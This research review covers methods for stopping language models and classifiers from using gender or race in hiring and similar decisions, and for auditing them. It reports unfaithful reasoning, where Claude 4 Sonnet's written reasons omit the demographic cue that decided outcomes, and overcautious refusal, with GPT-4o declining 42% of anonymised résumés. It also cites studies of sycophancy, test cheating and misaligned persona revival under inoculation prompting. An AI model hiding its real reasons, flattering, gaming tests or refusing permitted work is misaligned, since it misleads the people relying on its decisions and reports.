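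The choice of features mattered. When Marks and colleagues used labeled, balanced data to pick the 55 features with the strongest effect on gender, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. They couldn't apply SHIFT to individual neurons, the model's raw components, because people could make sense of hardly any of them.

SHIFT doesn't require anyone to name the cue beforehand, but the judges in this experiment had tied gender to the label themselves, so they already knew the cue. The results don't show whether someone without that knowledge would have picked the same 55 features.

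### Features that could be either

Some features were easy to judge. Marks and colleagues removed one because it responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Even for these, they wrote only that the first "probably" contributes to the use of gender and the second "probably" relates to profession.

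A feature that responds to midwifery would be harder to judge. It describes a job, so removing it discards evidence that someone works in nursing. But most midwives are women, and the feature might also respond to passages about mothers. In the tied data it would predict "nurse" either way, so its effect on accuracy there can't show whether it tracks the job or gender. A judge could check whether it responds to male midwives and to mothers in other professions. If it responds to both, the judge still has to choose between losing some evidence about the job and keeping some information about gender.

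Marks and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable the features were. Thirty of the most influential features for the biographies averaged 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for neurons. The raters often described a feature by its subject and overlooked its grammatical role. Someone can therefore find a feature easy to understand and still misjudge what it does. A high rating also doesn't mean two people would agree on whether to remove the feature.

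Removing features can also disrupt a classifier that was built around them. In Yin and colleagues' tests, SHIFT brought the measure for gender close to chance, but it raised accuracy on profession only from 69.6% to 72.8% with Gemma-2-2B and from 70.8% to 77.1% with the larger Gemma-2-9B. Refitting the classifier on the tied data then raised accuracy on profession to 94.2% with the smaller model and 96.0% with the larger one. So the information about profession was still there, but the old classifier couldn't use it well.

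In another method, people name what the model *should* use. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues listed 20 words, including "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". The only inputs to a new classifier were the similarities between each biography's activation and the model's activation for each word. It got 83.3% of professions right. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, this approach reached 90.1% and 94.7% on the two Gemma models, close to SHIFT after refitting, and nobody had to read features. But the list of words can bring the cue back if the model associates "nurse" itself with women.

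### Replacing the human judge

Reading dozens of features for every classifier is slow, so Karvonen and colleagues gave the job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude was given five passages that activated it and the words it promoted, then scored how closely the feature related to gender and to various professions. The researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labeled themselves. After that, Claude's agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude tended to miss real connections, so the researchers counted even its weakest positive score as a connection.

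This is moderate agreement on the judgment that breaks the tie. The prompt also listed gender as a concept to score, so a person had already named the cue.

Karvonen and colleagues' other option, which needs no judge, is to train a probe to recognize gender and switch off the features that contribute most to the probe's answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses this approach to avoid the cost and possible bias of a language-model judge. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaces human judgment with labels, and uses another set of labeled biographies to decide how many features to remove. These are reasonable ways to compare autoencoders. But labeled examples in which gender and profession vary separately would already distinguish the two, and a developer who had them could train the classifier on them directly.

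The automated tests also show that the method works whichever cue is forbidden. Because the Gemma classifier relied more on profession than on gender, Karvonen and colleagues removed *profession* features from it, and its accuracy at recognizing gender rose from 64% to 83%. Yin and colleagues' method finds influential features up to eight times faster than SHIFT, but a person still has to pick out the ones related to gender.

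### Asking for the cue during training

A warning may come too late if the model has already learned from data in which the cue and the label always coincide. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Telling the model at test time that a review in any category could receive any score made only a small difference.

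*Inoculation prompting* instead adds instructions to produce the unwanted behavior to the training data. Wichers and colleagues added sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts and left them out at test time. The best of six sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, and even the worst did substantially better than the warning. Sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse, so the instruction has to name the right cue.

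Their explanation is that training changes a model only where its answers differ from the data. If the added sentence already makes the model favor reviews that mention ambiance, training has less reason to build that preference into its normal behavior. As a rough formula,

change in normal reliance = k × (reliance in the data − reliance the sentence already produces)

where k is how much of the learning carries over to prompts without the sentence. Take an invented scale on which the model starts at 10, the data show a reliance of 90, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises normal reliance by 80, to 90. A sentence that already produces 50 limits the rise to 40, and one that produces 90 prevents it entirely. In the review experiment, the sentences that made the original model use ambiance most were indeed the most protective, with a correlation of 0.90.

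The same reasoning predicts that inoculation can block a wanted skill. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both empathetic and playful while asking it to be playful. The model didn't learn to be playful by default, but it didn't learn empathy either, probably because asking for playfulness already produces some empathy.

This is a particular worry when the cue and the label always coincide. "Decide by gender" gives the right answer for every training biography, so a model that follows it perfectly has nothing left to learn about an attorney's duties and must already know them. The problem was less severe for the reviews, because a model couldn't tell from ambiance whether a good review deserved a 3 or a 4.

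In another experiment, the cue and the label did always coincide. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposed the answer to a mathematics problem and was always right, so agreeing with the user and checking the answer led to the same verdict. Most training prompts that asserted the user was correct made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later. But small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Training prompts that asked for praise reduced the model's later praise, but it still agreed with wrong answers.

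### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation may tie a behavior to the training prompt without removing the behavior. When Wichers and colleagues put a sentence about ambiance back into the prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning taught models to identify as Hitler. With inoculation, the models never did so by default, but they did in 90% of answers under the inoculation prompt, and close paraphrases of it also brought the behavior back.

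*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that even a negated version of the training prompt often brought misbehavior back, though the strength of the effect varied widely. If the same is true of cues, a recruiter who writes "do not judge by gender" could revive the rule that inoculation was meant to contain. This is a guess, because the study tested general misbehavior rather than reliance on cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revive a behavior most strongly produce activations close to those of the training prompt. This closeness predicts revival better than similarity of wording does, so it can be used to look for such prompts.

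Inoculation also depends on the original model following the written instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to produce harmful behavior often failed to do so, possibly because the models refused. A training prompt that tells a model to judge people by gender might therefore give little protection if the model refuses to do so. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a learned label that ordinary text can't easily imitate. This worked well against cheating on programming tests, but in the mathematics task with the agreeable model, it led to more agreement with wrong answers than a competing inoculation method did.

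When every biography fits the gender rule, there is no need to choose which ones get the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt only to selected examples, and finds that missing examples of the unwanted behavior leaves more of that behavior in the trained model, while wrongly selecting harmless examples has little effect.

### What a person has to know

These methods require different knowledge from the person who breaks the tie.

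| Method | Must the person name the cue first? | What else the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Cue edits | Yes | How to change the cue and leave the duties alone |
| Content edits | No | Everything that makes someone an attorney rather than a paralegal |
| Inoculation prompt | Yes | Which wording makes the original model use the cue |
| List of wanted concepts | No | Words that cover the relevant duties |
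| SHIFT | No | How to recognize an irrelevant feature |

Suppose the attorneys' biographies all came from one website that ends each page with a phone number, and nobody noticed. Like the golf in the earlier example, the number would still predict "attorney" after cue edits, but not after content edits that left it in place. An inoculation prompt about gender wouldn't mention the phone number, but a list of legal duties would steer the classifier away from it even though nobody knew it was there.

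With SHIFT, a person might find a feature that responds to phone numbers and realize that it has nothing to do with legal work. But they can recognize the cue only if it appears as a feature. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations, and a classifier can use the missed part too.

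## Which channel holds up best on the same task?

The results so far come from different tasks, models and measures, so we can't use them to rank the channels. Hiring comes closest to a direct comparison, because Karvonen and Marks tried instructions and internal edits on the same résumés in June 2025. They took about 110 real résumés from people in information technology and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate.

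Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Tamkin and colleagues' study, also forbade discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement on equal opportunity. The simple prompts added little besides the résumé. The realistic ones also included a company's name and a description of its culture, copied from its careers page.

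The table gives the interview rate for Black applicants minus the rate for White applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The edit is affine editing, targeting the midpoint between the two groups. In the last two columns the résumés have no names, and the only sign of race is an alumni group at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory).

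| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | Same, with the edit | College only, with Meta's description | Same, with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

The instructions looked adequate until the company description was added, after which no wording was reliably best. With Mistral, the instruction that also forbade favoring disadvantaged groups left a gap of 4 points, while the other three left gaps of 13 to 15. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, the same instruction left a gap of 11 points, while the one about hidden assumptions left 5.

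The large gaps all favored Black applicants, and the models also tended to favor women, usually by a smaller margin. Phrases about diversity on Meta's page could explain the direction, but the bias persisted in the commercial models after Karvonen and Marks deleted them.

Leniency may explain part of the contrast between simple and realistic prompts. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. With realistic prompts, acceptance fell furthest in Mistral (to 40%) and Gemma-3 12B (to 54%), which also developed the largest gaps.

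But a rough calculation suggests that Meta's description increased Mistral's reliance on race as well as making it stricter. With the description, Mistral accepted 34% of White and 46% of Black applicants, a difference of 0.49 in log-odds. The same difference around its earlier acceptance rate of 87% would produce a gap of 5 or 6 points, but the observed gap was 1.9 points.

### Reasoning before the answer

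Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average racial gaps of about one point or less with the simple prompt and 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. Karvonen and Marks then asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, and report that this removed the bias. But in their detailed results, Gemini's gap fell almost to zero while GPT-4o's still averaged 3.8 points. The reasoning test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter rule that came next. The Claude figures therefore don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

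That rule told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With it, the average gaps were between 5 and 8 points even with reasoning, and none of the written reasons mentioned race or gender. A gap in points can understate the harm when few people are selected. Under one instruction, GPT-4o interviewed 12.6% of the Black applicants and 6.3% of the White ones, which is a gap of only 6.3 points but twice the rate.

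### What the edit did to everyone else

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit kept bias below 2.5%. This is true of the averages over four instructions, but individual results were sometimes worse, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favored applicants from the mostly White colleges by 4.5 percentage points, and with another it favored women by 5.4. Some scatter is unavoidable because the samples are small enough that one percentage point is only about two applicants.

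The edit also changed how many applicants got an interview. In Mistral, both racial groups ended at about 33%, close to the earlier rate for White applicants. In Gemma-3 12B, both ended at 67%, up from 48% for White and 59% for Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks say such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but that doesn't explain why Gemma's rate rose well above even the favored group's original rate. In a test with General Motors' description and the top-10% rule, Gemma-3 12B accepted 51% of White and 60% of Black applicants with one instruction. After the edit, it accepted 80% of each group, too many for an employer who wants a short list.

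Without blinded answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether these new rates are closer to what the model would have decided without knowing race. Gemma-3 12B also had the largest drop on MMLU, the general knowledge test, at 3.7 points.

The comparison is also limited because every run included an instruction. It therefore tested the edit only as an addition to an instruction, and the results don't show how much the instructions helped.

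### Smaller models, where the edit traveled badly

Two months earlier, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported a less encouraging result for two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan wrote short artificial profiles of university and job applicants. Each admissions profile gave a grade average, the number of student clubs, the number of recommendation letters and a name suggesting that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

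These models favored different groups. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants. LLaMA hired 83% of Asian, 79% of Latino, 66% of Black and 50% of White applicants.

To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave the model the same qualifications with a name from each race, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0:

bias score = 100 × average over profiles of the standard deviation of the four decisions

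The score is 0 if race never changes the answer and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections. The table shows why the score should be read alongside the acceptance rate.

| Instruction | Gemma, admissions: score | Gemma, admissions: accepted | LLaMA, hiring: score | LLaMA, hiring: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 26.8 | 69% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 1.8 | 99% |
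| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 1.3 | 99% |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.5 | 4% | 0.6 | 100% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | 0% | 0.7 | 100% |

Gemma either became more biased or rejected nearly everyone, and LLaMA accepted nearly everyone. Every low score here therefore comes from giving almost all applicants the same answer.

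For the internal edit, Nguyen and Tan searched for a *race subspace*, a set of directions that represent race. Suppose Scott has strong grades and Deandre has weak ones. They ran the model on both profiles and copied part of Deandre's activation into Scott's. They then adjusted which part they copied until the model's answer matched the one it gives for a profile with Scott's grades and Deandre's name. The best subspace produced the matching answer 85% of the time for admissions in Gemma and about 72% of the time in LLaMA.

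Replacing each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races cut Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 (57%) in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 (38%) in hiring. LLaMA's score fell by a third in admissions, where the edit put White applicants ahead of Asian ones, but rose from 26.8 to 37.8 in hiring. Deleting the subspace instead of averaging it reduced Gemma's bias in admissions even more, but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

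They also tried the admissions subspace in new settings. In hiring, removing it reduced Gemma's score from 7.3 to 2.7 with little change in acceptance. But removing a random subspace of the same size reduced the score to 4.0, so targeting race contributed less than it first appears. When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit cut acceptance from 41% to 4%. A subspace learned from lists did better on sentences, where it lowered the score from 10.9 to 6.4 and barely changed acceptance.

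### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and deliberately took their directions from Tamkin and colleagues' artificial scenarios, then tested them on real résumés. Their edit still worked after a larger change of text than the one that made Nguyen and Tan's edit fail.

Some of the difference comes from how the studies measure bias. Karvonen and Marks subtract one group's interview rate from the other's, so opposite effects on different résumés can cancel, while the bias score counts both. Nguyen and Tan's transfer from admissions to hiring looks excellent by Karvonen and Marks's measure, with Gemma's gap between White and Black applicants falling from 9.8 points to 0.8. The result on bulleted lists would be a failure by any measure.

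The size of the edit could also explain the difference. Karvonen and Marks adjusted one direction for race and one for gender at each layer. Nguyen and Tan's subspace for Gemma had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, enough to hold a lot of information besides race. Nguyen and Tan also edited only the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers. A subspace fitted there to reproduce changed decisions might easily pick up part of the decision, which would explain why the model answered "no" to almost everyone when the subspace was applied to a new format.

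The choice of layers may matter too. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer, so later layers could still draw information from the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer at every word. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage decisions in Gemma-3 12B by moving activations along the average difference between applications with Black-associated and White-associated names. This reversed decisions mainly in the middle layers, although the difference kept growing until near the last layer. It also worked much better in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction was the opposite one in Qwen2.5, another open model. However, they multiplied the average difference by up to 40, so the model may respond differently to the much smaller differences that real names produce.

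If Gemma-3 12B responds unevenly to ordinary differences as well, the midpoint between two groups isn't neutral for that model. That might be why Karvonen and Marks's edit raised the model's acceptance rate so much, though neither study tested this.

Nguyen and Tan got clearly worse results from LLaMA than from Gemma with the same method, and both models are far smaller than any that Karvonen and Marks edited. Larger models may represent race more consistently across tasks, but neither study ran its method on the other's models, so we can only guess whether size explains the difference in their results.

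Finally, the examples that define the direction differ. Nguyen and Tan created the profiles for each task by filling one template with different names and numbers. Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios covered many kinds of decision, so features of any one layout should mostly average out. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, offer related evidence from a model that predicts from tables instead of text. They learned race directions from edited pairs of records in two collections, one about urinary infections in children and one about reoffending, and tested each direction on both.

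Some pairs changed only the recorded race. In others, a language model also changed the details it predicted race would affect. Seven of the eight combinations reduced the average effect of race on the predicted probability. The exception was a direction from reoffending records with only race changed, which *increased* the effect on those same records by 0.165. That direction still reduced the effect on the infection records, so a direction can transfer to a new task and fail on the data it came from. A direction from the fuller edits of the reoffending records reduced the effect by 0.046 on those records and by 0.088 on the infection records, with no significant loss of accuracy. The fuller edits were also filtered and gave a smaller sample, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their quality.

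The most likely explanations seem to be the variety of the examples and the editing of every layer, because either would make an edit depend less on one prompt's layout. None of these studies tested the two separately, though this would be fairly easy to do, for example by taking a single direction from the varied scenarios and applying it to one layer of Gemma 2B.

### Newer models, same question

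Developers have since replaced the models in both 2025 studies, and later evidence on whether the problem remains is mixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of at most 3 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

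These gaps are smaller than the 6 to 9 points in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests, but the prompts were also plainer, naming the firm and the job without describing company culture. GPT-4o mini, from the same generation as GPT-4o, had a gap of only 0.6 points with these prompts, so a small gap here doesn't show that a newer model's gap would stay small if the prompt included text from Meta's careers page.

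*Minimal But Conditional* (July 2026), an audit of three current models, is better evidence on that point. It tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit, but the effects of race and gender stayed very small. The open-weight model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status. Together, the two audits make general claims about "LLM hiring bias" risky, so an employer has to test the particular model with the particular prompt.

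Instructions did no better in the one partial replication that tested them. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced this difference by 0.02, which was not significant. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference because it made the two versions of each résumé identical. They tested only one wording of the instruction and no edits to internal features.

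The finding about reasoning also looks fragile. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested eighteen models on anonymized résumés that still contained subtle cultural markers, and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias. Reasoning gives a model more chances to use both job-relevant facts and hints about someone's background.

### Comparisons that include training

No study found for this report tests counterfactual training data, instructions and internal edits on the same hiring task. The closest older comparison is *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021), which covers all three kinds of method in earlier language models. Its prompt-based method only affects how a model generates text, so the survey could not test it on other language tasks. *BiasEdit* (2025) compares editing a model's weights against using counterfactual data or a prompt-based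 method, but it uses a test of stereotyped sentences rather than a hiring task.

Instructions can work very well on questions about stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods on seven models. One question describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks who is productive. Asking Qwen2.5 to think step by step and avoid bias raised its share of acceptable answers from 44% to 87%, while training it on answers that contradict stereotypes left it at 44%.

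Differences between the tasks help explain the contrast with hiring. The office question provides no evidence about productivity, so a model that detects the stereotype can decline to choose. A model screening résumés has to decide, and detecting the applicant's race doesn't show what the decision would have been without it. The office question's scoring also accepts any answer that goes against the stereotype, so a model could score perfectly while still relying on the cue, by always calling the wheelchair user productive.

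*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports yet another ranking, on a task where models judge whether an argument is logically valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. On a measure that penalizes being swayed by believability, Qwen2.5 7B scored 98.6 in English with further training, 95.0 with an internal edit and 81.7 with step-by-step prompting. Logic is easy to train on because every example has a right answer. Hiring data usually contain past decisions instead of right answers, and the employer may want to correct those decisions.

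### What each channel costs to use

| Channel | Access to the model | What the developer has to supply | Cost for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on edited copies | Ability to train it | A known cue, a good editor and correct labels | None beyond the usual |
| Averaging over edited copies | Ability to query it | A known cue and a good editor | One query per version, plus the editing |
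| Instruction | Ability to query it | A sentence | A slightly longer prompt |
| Internal edit | The weights | Labeled examples of the cue, or someone to judge features | A small calculation at each edited layer |

Most employers who use a commercial model cannot edit its internal features, as the access column shows. Karvonen and Marks could measure bias in Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini but could apply their edit only to the open models, so their best remedy was not tested on the three products an employer was most likely to buy. The company that owns a model could apply the edit itself, but it would have to decide for all its customers which tasks the ban covers.

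A developer can average a model's answers over edited copies of a résumé without access to the weights, but the number of copies grows quickly with each added attribute. Two genders and four races make eight versions of every résumé. Whoever edits the copies also has to recognize a college or a club as a sign of race, whereas Karvonen and Marks's edit to internal features reduced the effect of colleges even though nobody had listed colleges as a cue.

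Instructions are so easy to add that there is little reason to leave them out, provided someone compares the decisions with and without them. Nguyen and Tan's results show why that comparison is needed. Even deleting the name needs testing, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés when Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a privacy filter's placeholder.

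## Can an outsider check what was forbidden and whether the model obeys?

A regulator or rejected applicant who wants to know whether a hiring model ignores gender needs to check both what the developers decided and whether the model complies. The developers' decisions include which cue they banned and what the model should do instead. Both checks matter because a model can break a sensible ban or comply perfectly with a bad one.

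Of the three methods, a written instruction makes it easiest for an outsider to see what was forbidden. Anyone who reads "ignore the applicant's gender" can object that it doesn't mention women's colleges, which can also reveal gender. But the instruction doesn't show whether the model followed it. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B not to discriminate, its bias score rose.

An outsider can also read through a set of edited examples and see that Peter became Petra while the label stayed "attorney". The editor's rule is harder to infer. If a women's college is left unchanged in every pair, the outsider can't tell whether the editor decided that colleges are legitimate evidence or never thought about them. The outsider also needs evidence that the developer trained on those examples, and in what proportion, because a thousand perfect pairs have little effect among a million unedited biographies.

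An internal edit is an exact operation that anyone with the model's weights can repeat. But a direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether the two groups of texts behind it differed in anything besides race. A list of switched-off features is only as informative as the features' descriptions. Karvonen and Marks published their code, data and experiment logs, so an outsider can recalculate their directions. With a closed commercial model, the outsider would have to trust the company's claim that the edit was switched on.

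### Reading the model's reasons

The easiest test of compliance is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks tried this with Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason before answering, in a hiring scenario where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning for those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

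A few of the 63 decisions may have flipped by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs the steps to reach an answer, as in a hard calculation. Most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision, so the model can give only true reasons and still omit the one that decided the outcome. Someone who reads a single file will find nothing wrong with it, because the violation shows only when the same résumé gets a different answer under another name.

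### Finding cues that nobody named

To make that comparison, an auditor has to know which cue to change. UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used to test BERT's reliance on "never", also automates the search for cues.

A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task, and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One could check, for example, whether the second sentence contains "never". Another model checks that the code matches the description, and the first model rewrites faulty lines. Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the patterns on 5,000 examples and kept those that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. They also dropped patterns that predicted the label poorly or were so common under it that they might define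 it, which left ten for the sentence pairs.

The next steps test the model. Some pairs contain "never" although the second sentence does not contradict the first, and a model that relies on the word will answer "contradiction" unusually often for those pairs. If a pattern passes this screening, GPT-4o edits it out of a sample of texts. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct answer is still the same. Failed edits go back with feedback. For each successful edit, the measure is

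Δp = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text)

A pattern counts as a shortcut the model uses if removing it lowers this probability by a meaningful and statistically significant amount.

A strong correlation in the data did not reliably indicate that a model relied on the pattern. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10, far higher than that of "never" alone, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. In two collections of film reviews, the patterns had average odds ratios of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 of them, and BERT relied on none. They expected this because words that express a reviewer's opinion are relevant to the task. A simpler reason may also be that an edit that keeps the review positive leaves other positive words in place, so the prediction would change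 little even if the model was using the deleted word.

UNMASK also found ten patterns in a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, and together these covered six of the eight identities that people had labeled in the collection, although UNMASK did not have access to those labels. It missed "male" and "female", so an auditor who depended on it would not have tested for gender.

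In a check of 100 of the edits, 94 kept the right label. But a line of code cannot express a shortcut such as topic or tone, and an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each. The method also needs training examples and the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get. Someone still has to decide whether a pattern is forbidden. In UNMASK, the language model makes an initial decision by judging what is "not logically necessary".

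### When the answer key is biased

UNMASK compares a model's answers to original and edited texts. Many audits instead compare a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, which may contain the discrimination the audit is meant to detect. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such comparisons can be.

They used an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in eleven US cities. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience at different ages. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the résumés were comparable, this difference measures age discrimination more directly than ordinary hiring records can.

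Sariola and colleagues trained software to imitate the callbacks and measured fairness by its false positives, the applicants it selects but the labels mark as rejected. An invented example from the paper shows how the labels affect this measure. Suppose 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, 20 older applicants were rejected only because of their age, and the software selects 15 from each group. The second row shows the result with corrected labels.

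| Answer key | Younger applicants wrongly selected | Older applicants wrongly selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' decisions | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 10 points |
| Corrected decisions | 45 of 120 | 5 of 80 | 31 points |

The software made the same selections in both rows, but the gap tripled. It grew partly because 15 older applicants whom employers had passed over but the software rightly selected no longer count as false positives. An auditor should therefore also check how many qualified people in each group the software rejects.

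In the real data, Sariola and colleagues tested a common remedy, which deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. They compared it with repairing the labels. For each applicant, they estimated

age effect = P(callback if younger) − P(callback if older)

with everything else on the résumé unchanged. They then turned some younger applicants' callbacks into rejections and some older applicants' rejections into callbacks until the rates matched. The aim was to change the decisions that age had most likely affected. For the older group, however, the published procedure picks the applicants with the *smallest* estimated age effect, which doesn't fit that aim and may be a misprint.

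The table gives the results for one type of classifier, a random forest. A positive gap means that the false positives favor younger applicants.

| Training labels | Test labels | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 3.8 |
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | As recorded | −3.1 |
| Callback rates equalized by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 |

The common remedy of deleting rejected applicants makes the totals match but doesn't correct the remaining decisions, so the software still learns from them. The remedy seems to have overcorrected and favored older applicants when it is tested against the employers' decisions, but it still favors younger ones when the test labels are repaired. The remaining gap was 9.5 points with a neural network.

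The error can be larger when the groups also differ in a useful skill. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. The neural network then appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points on the recorded labels and younger applicants by 27 points on the repaired labels.

The repaired labels are estimates too, and the last row of the table has an advantage because the same method repaired both the training and the test labels. The classifiers were also weak, with an AUROC below 0.6. The gaps may therefore differ in size for other software, but the change of sign is a good reason to distrust an audit that treats past decisions as correct.

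A screening tool can look unbiased because it is bad at judging résumés, which *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls an "illusion of neutrality". A tool that selects people at random, for example, treats every group alike. An audit should therefore also check whether the tool can tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a tool advances 30% of Black and 50% of White applicants for engineering jobs, and the reverse for sales jobs. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two, the tool advances 40% of both groups overall. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports that a 2026 study of 4 million real applications found that a tool can pass an audit of the totals while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. In the same study, more than a quarter of the applications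 from Black job seekers went to positions where the results would trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Such gaps don't by themselves establish that the software used race, because applicants' qualifications for a role may also differ.

### What internal measurements can establish

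An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for a cue even when the answers seem fair. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this for three open-weight models in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They wrote sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others typical of beginners. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave them an expertise direction, and a user's position along that direction is the expertise score.

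Fuentes and Mueller then asked the models career questions from 20 occupations, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman." For each version, they recorded the expertise score and the reading level of the answer, reasoning that a model gives more complex answers to people it represents as experts. The scores differed more between demographic groups than the reading levels did. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. For hiring, they again report internal differences between groups, but no significant differences in who was hired.

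The paper concludes that behavioral tests underestimate the associations inside models. The evidence for race and gender is less firm than this conclusion suggests, because the caption of the paper's main chart reports no significant differences for either. The clearest unwanted difference was for income, but reading levels also differed by income, so a behavioral test would have found it too.

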